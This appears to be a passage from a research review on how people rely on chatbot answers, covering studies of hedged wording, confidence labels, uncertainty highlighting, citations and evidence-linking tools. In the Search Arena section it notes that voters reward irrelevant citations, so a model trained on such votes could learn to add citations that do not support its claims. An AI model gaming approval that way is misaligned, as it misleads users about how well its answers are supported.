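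The results differ when we compare hedged and unhedged answers within each group. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges lowered it only from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. First-person hedges may have made people doubt the unhedged answers as well. People's explanations are consistent with this, since 20.7% in the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group.

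Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The improvement therefore came from people being more cautious, not from the hedges showing them which answers to doubt. Caution helps when half the answers are wrong and people can find the right ones online.

In an exploratory analysis, people's accuracy with an impersonal hedge rose from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions the AI got wrong but fell from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions it got right. At these rates, the hedge improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers are right. For the first-person hedge, both changes were smaller and the limit is about 74%. Both limits are rough, but they suggest that a product should hedge selectively.

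The group that never saw the AI's answers did best overall. Seeing the answers without hedges raised people's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when the AI was right and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% when the AI was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate system, its answers would raise overall accuracy only if more than about three quarters of them were right.

Zhou and colleagues found a much stronger response to wording. They showed 25 people the beginning of a reply to a trivia question, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. People chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the wording was hedged. They chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when the wording was confident, and also when it expressed neither confidence nor doubt. Hedges may have changed behaviour much less in Kim and colleagues' study because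 participants saw a full answer with links and had to do any checking themselves, while Zhou and colleagues' participants could choose to look something up without any effort.

In a second experiment, people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the answer was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got no points for looking the answer up. For one group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. After these errors, the group's scores stayed lower in the last 30 rounds, even though confident wording was by then a reliable sign of a right answer.

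### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. They had people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, then estimate the chance that each answer was right. In the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions. They didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers had calculated from its probabilities.

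The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The researchers then varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident, which suggests that they understood the wording. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them recognise errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that contained only a statement of confidence.

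When an answer's wording matches the model's confidence, readers should be better able to judge whether the answer is right. To estimate the effect, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to match. Readers' estimates in this subset were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Because this analysis only selected from existing ratings, it doesn't show how people would respond to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

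Readers' own answers did not improve, even when the wording matched the model's confidence. Someone who correctly doubts an answer still needs a way to find a better one, and the multiple-choice questions were too specialised for most readers. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

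### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A single score can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays on 192 people, using the same kind of medical questions as Kim and colleagues. Again, half of the eight answers were wrong, and people could open links or search the web. There were four groups of 48:

- One group saw no uncertainty.
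- One saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer.
- One saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- One saw words shaded red, with darker shades for less certain words.

All the groups read the same answers, written by GPT-4o mini. These are the estimated rates:

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answer correct |
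|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading words to show uncertainty raised people's overall agreement with the answers from 67.4% to 73.0%. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. They may have accepted more because most words in an answer have little or no shading, which could make the text look reliable. Some people used the shading to decide what to check, while others found it distracting.

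Marking uncertainty in the steps didn't change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw the marked steps clicked links for 31.8% of questions and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat the diagram as a substitute for checking.

This may have done less harm than it could have, because many of the searches people skipped may have been unnecessary. People who saw the diagram searched for about 34% of the questions the model got wrong, which matches the overall search rate in the group without a display, but for only 16% of the questions it got right.

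None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The researchers point out that the models' scores were often overconfident and that the questions were hard even for people who checked. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being highly confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right.

The study can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effects of other differences between the displays. The shading used word probabilities, while the other two displays used scores the model generated as text, and the displays also looked very different. The researchers chose this design because products would probably use a different method at each level of detail. Still, another way of marking words might not raise agreement.

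### Confidence labels in everyday questions

Warren and colleagues ran interviews, a survey and a large experiment, all in the United States. They first interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for a chatbot with confidence labels. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and several would have used the label to decide how much to check. But they disagreed about what confidence meant, and some changed their minds about its meaning during the interview.

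The differences matter in practice. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and has the label "85% confident":

| What the reader thinks 85% means | What the reader expects |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | A 15% chance that it is wrong |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | About three wrong claims |
| The share that comes from the cited source | About three claims from elsewhere |
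| The chatbot has already checked the answer | Little or nothing left to check |

One interviewee said there would be no need to check a very confident answer. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, although readers can't tell from a percentage alone what it measures. Interviewees also wanted to see what the score was based on, and said that a confident wrong answer would damage their trust more than a hesitant right one.

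The May 2025 survey covered 1,000 adults who used AI at least once a month. Nearly 95% said they checked its answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common, but 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. These are self-reports, and the gap between reported and recorded link use in Kim and colleagues' study suggests that people may check less than they say.

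In the experiment, 5,151 adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The screenshot had one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
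- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low confidence. This difference is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation (the typical spread in people's ratings). The difference between right and wrong answers was almost the same, with right answers averaging 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. People therefore had little idea which answers were wrong, even though one wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day.

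Differences between the indicators were also small. The confidence label produced the highest initial trust and the percentage the lowest, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. After people learned whether the answer was right, the indicator no longer significantly affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

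Once people were told whether the answer was right, they no longer needed an estimate, so it isn't surprising that the indicators stopped mattering. In ordinary use, nobody tells them, so the result doesn't show that indicators are useless. Trust also fell further after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues see this as a reason to be cautious about displaying high confidence, but trust may have fallen further partly because it started higher.

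The experiment measured people's opinions, not whether they relied on the answer. People rated a single screenshot, couldn't open the sources, and had no decision to make. The confidence level was also unrelated to whether the answer was right, so the study can't show whether an accurate confidence indicator would help people who use a chatbot every day.

### Hiding or highlighting doubtful text

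A product could remove a doubtful detail instead of warning readers about it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 people answer questions using AI-written text in one of five versions. The original might say that someone studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950. Two versions kept this wording and highlighted either the doubtful or the reliable parts. A fourth replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", and the fifth made them vague, saying that the person moved "to another country in the 1950s".

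People trusted the versions with doubtful details removed or made vague more than the other versions, and did not think those answers were any worse. But the study used human labels for each fact, taken from the FActScore dataset, and the researchers corrected the vague sentences by hand. An automatic checker would make more mistakes.

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, two of which are unsupported, and a product hides everything that GauntletScore flags. At its average keep and catch rates, it would hide about three supported claims and leave an unsupported one in place about half the time. Readers would trust the answer more without knowing that it might still contain an error. Highlighting a flagged detail would let readers check it, which they can't do if they see only "another country" instead of "Paris".

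Showing factuality scores can raise people's trust. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), people preferred a version that coloured every phrase according to its score. They found it easier to check than plain text, and seeing the scores increased their trust. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that all six of its designs for showing scores raised trust.

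In that study, people who had doubted the plain answer became more trusting after seeing the scores, while those who had trusted it became less so. The scores may have corrected both groups, but some of the change would probably have happened without the scores, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the cues give people different information. A hedge expresses only doubt, while a display that scores every phrase or word also shows which parts are probably right, so it can reassure people as well as warn them. This could explain why hedges reduced agreement in Kim and colleagues' experiment but shaded words increased it in Villavicencio and colleagues'.

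The participants differed too. Without any cue, Kim and colleagues' participants accepted about 67% of the wrong answers in 2023, compared with 52% in the 2026 study. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited people with degrees, many of whom already knew that AI makes mistakes. Because these participants accepted fewer wrong answers without a cue, there was less overreliance for a cue to correct.

People also need a way to act on their doubts. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search for the answer, and those without AI found the right one about three quarters of the time. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had to rely on their own knowledge and the model's explanation, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one.

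Trust ratings can't show which display is best. Do and Geyer count higher trust as a benefit, but it is a benefit only if people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. An organisation could test this by trying a display on its own staff, using questions with known answers and the model it plans to use. It should record acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and let staff search if they could do so at work.

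Readers with limited time also have to decide which parts of a long answer to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that ranks the doubtful parts, explains why each might be wrong and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, checking was more efficient with the system than with confidence cues alone, and people found the work less demanding. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the benefit reliably.

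## What people do when an answer shows its sources

A citation can affect readers in two ways. It lets them open the page and check the answer (the checking effect), and it makes the answer look as if someone has already checked it (the appearance effect). Suppose a chatbot gives the year the Mill Lane footbridge opened and adds a link. Compared with the same answer without a link, readers should respond like this:

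| What the reader does | Right answer (1964) | Wrong answer (1962) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a page that gives 1964 | Accepts it more often | Accepts it less often |
| Opens a page that gives 1962 | Accepts it less often | Accepts it more often |
| Opens nothing | Accepts it more often | Accepts it more often |

Readers who followed a link to the council's minutes would see that the answer was wrong. The visitor leaflet contains the same error, so readers who checked the answer there would think it was right. Checking a cited page therefore helps only if the page itself is correct.

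Even when the linked page is good, the link's overall effect depends on how many readers open it. Suppose 60 of 100 readers accept a wrong answer when it has no link. With a link to the minutes, 20 readers open the page, and only 8 of them accept the answer. The other 80 don't open it, and 56 of them accept the answer because the link reassures them. The total rises from 60 to 64, even though the link helped the readers who opened it. At these rates, the link lowers the total only if more than a third of readers open it.

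### Varying explanations and sources separately

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how 308 adults in the United States responded to explanations and sources. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. In each group of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with three links, and one with both. People could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

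The researchers wrote the explanations with ChatGPT and took the links from Perplexity. These are the shares of answers that people accepted:

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

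Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 6. The 6-point rise wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the more realistic test is adding sources to an explanation, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

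The best format depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people did best with sources and no explanation, getting about 53% of the questions right. If they responded in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% right with both sources and an explanation, 72% with an explanation alone and 69% with sources alone. Showing both is better than showing only sources once the model is right more than about 57% of the time.

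People opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, while 45 did so on all four occasions. Opening a source went with better final answers:

| | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| Had sources but opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Had no sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |

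This comparison doesn't prove that opening a source caused the improvement, because people who click may be more careful in other ways. Those who opened one spent about twice as long on each question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. Many people wrote that they had changed their answer because a source contradicted Theta, which suggests that checking helped. But even people who opened a source got 63% of these questions wrong. The researchers had chosen three links at random from Perplexity's list, so the page someone opened may not have had the information needed to answer the question.

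People who were shown sources but opened none did slightly better than people without sources, though chance could explain the difference. If the appearance effect had been at work, they would have accepted more wrong answers. The effect is easier to see in what people reported. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although about two thirds of those answers were still wrong. Twenty-nine participants also wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources.

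Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so Brazil's share is roughly half. People could have disproved these answers without opening a link, but they accepted 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in ChatGPT's text and affected only three questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

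The experiment was a favourable test of sources in one respect, because the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A person who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. In actual products, citations often don't support the sentences they are attached to. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might increase overreliance by making an answer look more trustworthy.

### Random and invented citations

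Researchers can isolate the effect of a citation's appearance by showing people citations that can't support the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one or five. The citations were either results from a Google search for the text of the answer or random links from earlier participants' questions.

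Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so random citations raised it by only about 0.13 points over no citation.

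The 0.13-point increase is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random. The analysis treated all the ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published margins. The program searched for the relevant citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, and nobody confirmed that the cited pages supported it.

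The citations were small numbers that showed a web address when someone moved the mouse over them. People checked citations this way for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 42% of the people shown citations did so at least once. People made more checks when an answer had five citations than when it had one. When people had checked random citations, the answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the average for answers without citations. This is consistent with the appearance effect disappearing once people look at the citations, but the number of checked answers was small.

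People also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Moving the mouse over a citation number is a very limited check, because it shows the page's address but not its contents. Doubt may have led people to check, or seeing the address may have made them doubtful. Even after checking a random citation, people did not rate ChatGPT's later answers lower.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence from 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. They showed people text from Google's AI Overviews for nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Some people saw the text with reference links and some without. When they included links, the researchers used valid ones in some cases and broken or invented ones in others.

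Links raised people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it with a friend, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. An invented reference can't support the text, so its effect must come from its appearance. The effect was larger among people with less education. Highlighting the text to show the model's confidence reduced trust and willingness to share, even when some of the text was marked as highly certain.

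Li and Aral measured trust and intentions to share, so their results don't show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer. This may partly explain why their results differ from those of the experiment with Theta, where sources raised confidence but reduced acceptance of wrong answers. A link can make people more confident in answers generally and still help the minority who open it reject a wrong one.

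People who trusted the AI results more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating them. In Ding and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who checked citations trusted the answers less. A click can therefore mean that someone doubts an answer or that they like it and want to read more. A company that sees more clicks after redesigning its citations can't assume that people are checking more carefully.

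### Which answers people prefer

Preferences matter because developers use people's ratings to compare and train models. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from AI models with web search. Visitors to a public website typed their own requests, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could vote for the better one.

The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses. They added the difference between the two answers on a feature such as the number of citations:

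chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + βd)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference on a normalised scale, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong, an answer whose citation count is one unit higher on this scale has about a 55% chance of winning instead of 50%.

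The researchers then had a program compare cited pages with the claims in about 800 conversations. They found a β of 0.285 for citations that supported the claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Voters favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much as those with more supporting ones. A model trained on votes like these could learn to add citations whether or not they supported its claims.

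These are correlations, so they don't show that adding an irrelevant link would win votes. Voters also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334), and a long answer has room for more citations of every kind. Reasoning models generally won more often even though they cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. The experiments on trust, which used random or broken links, give better evidence about the effect of the link itself.

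Voters also tended to favour answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad or not recent enough for the question. Voters who rejected these answers may therefore not have thought Wikipedia was inaccurate.

### Showing the evidence beside the claim

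If few people open links, a product can put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for questions about scientific papers. It uses a language model to split both the papers and the chatbot's answer into claims, then matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim from a paper, with its evidence. The tool also lists relevant claims that are in the papers but missing from the answer, which an ordinary citation can't show.

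The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an interface that showed the source text when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

| | Ordinary sources | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
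| Similarity of final text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered trust and usability. The differences in clicks and in how similar the final text was to the draft could be due to chance. The researchers measured reliance by this similarity, which is 1 minus the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer version, so a score of 1 means that someone left the draft unchanged. People became more sceptical of the model but did not rewrite significantly more of its text.

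Lack of time is a likely reason people didn't act on their doubts. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and the tool took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one said it made them rely on the AI more. Some also found the screen cluttered. Participants might have acted on their doubts if they'd had a faster tool and a real paper to finish.

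The similarity score is also a rough measure of overreliance, because people can sensibly leave an accurate sentence unchanged or reword a false one without correcting it. Counting how many planted errors people corrected would show more directly whether PaperTrail helped.

Numbers from data analysis are harder to check because there may be no sentence to compare them with. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that analyses an online shop's records and reports that 31.30% of users abandoned their purchases at a certain stage. A manager might ask whether that means 31.30% of all users or only of those who had put something in their cart.

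In the researchers' system, the manager can hover over the number to see how the chatbot calculated it. The program selected people in South Africa who were using mobile devices. Of these, 67.3% added an item to their cart and 36% went on to the checkout. The difference is 31.3% of the whole group. Most chatbots offer only the program code, which this manager might not be able to read.

Law and colleagues tested the system in two experiments with 90 people each. Every person rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), and saw the calculation steps, the code or no explanation. All the claims in one experiment were correct. In the other, four were wrong, for example because the program had forgotten to select an age group. These are the average ratings from the experiment with errors:

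| | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Calculation steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw no explanation rated the wrong claims as fairly accurate, while those who saw the steps firmly rejected them. This effect was much larger than any in the studies of web links. However, the panel with the steps was already open and the system had marked the errors in red, so people didn't have to decide to check or find the mistake themselves.

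The experiment shows that people respond well to a correct warning with clear evidence beside it. An automatic checker would miss some errors and mark them in blue as correct. People might then accept those errors more readily than they would without any marks, which the experiment didn't test. It also measured ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would make better decisions.

### Checking in laboratories and in real conversations

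The rate at which people check sources varies greatly between studies:

| Study | What people did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, interviews | Checked a source while thinking aloud | 64% of answers with sources |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, no uncertainty shown | Opened a link | 56% of questions |
| The 2024 study of hedges | Opened a link | 31% to 35% of questions |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Opened a link | 26% of answers with sources |
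| Ding and colleagues | Moved the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |

The highest rate comes from video calls in which 16 people described their thoughts as they worked. The researchers had first suggested asking ChatGPT for sources. People probably also check more when they know someone is watching. The medical questions in the hedging study and in Villavicencio and colleagues' study may also have seemed more worth checking than trivia.

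These rates may not hold in everyday use. Participants usually answer questions that someone else chose, and nothing happens to them if they are wrong. A parent looking up the dose of a child's medicine has a much stronger reason to open the source. But asking participants to judge answers may remind them to check when they otherwise wouldn't. Most experiments also last less than an hour, so participants have little chance to learn which sources are reliable.

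Records of real conversations avoid some of these problems. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the messages that users sent next. The conversations came from one collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another of chats that users had agreed to contribute. A language model classified a message as checking if the user asked for a source or wrote "Are you sure?", and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction.

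When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, people checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of their replies. This questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to answers of this kind, people questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations about technical problems were more likely to be in this group than those about writing.

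About 32% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small review found that about a third of these apparent appeals were false matches, which would lower the 32% to about 21%. Users probably saw web addresses in more than 1.33% of answers, because the records don't preserve every link. Even Perplexity, which is built around web sources, had addresses in only 0.5% of its recorded answers.

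Users questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. After adjusting for platform, topic, length and other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high when an answer had an address, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. Links may prompt people to look more closely, or people who already doubt a chatbot may ask for links and then keep questioning its answers.

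In this study, checking an answer means asking the chatbot about it, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did. That isn't an independent check. The records contain no clicks or outside searches, and they leave out people who stopped replying. Some people who appeared to accept an answer may have compared it with a reliable source in another window, and some who typed "Are you sure?" may have believed whatever the chatbot replied.
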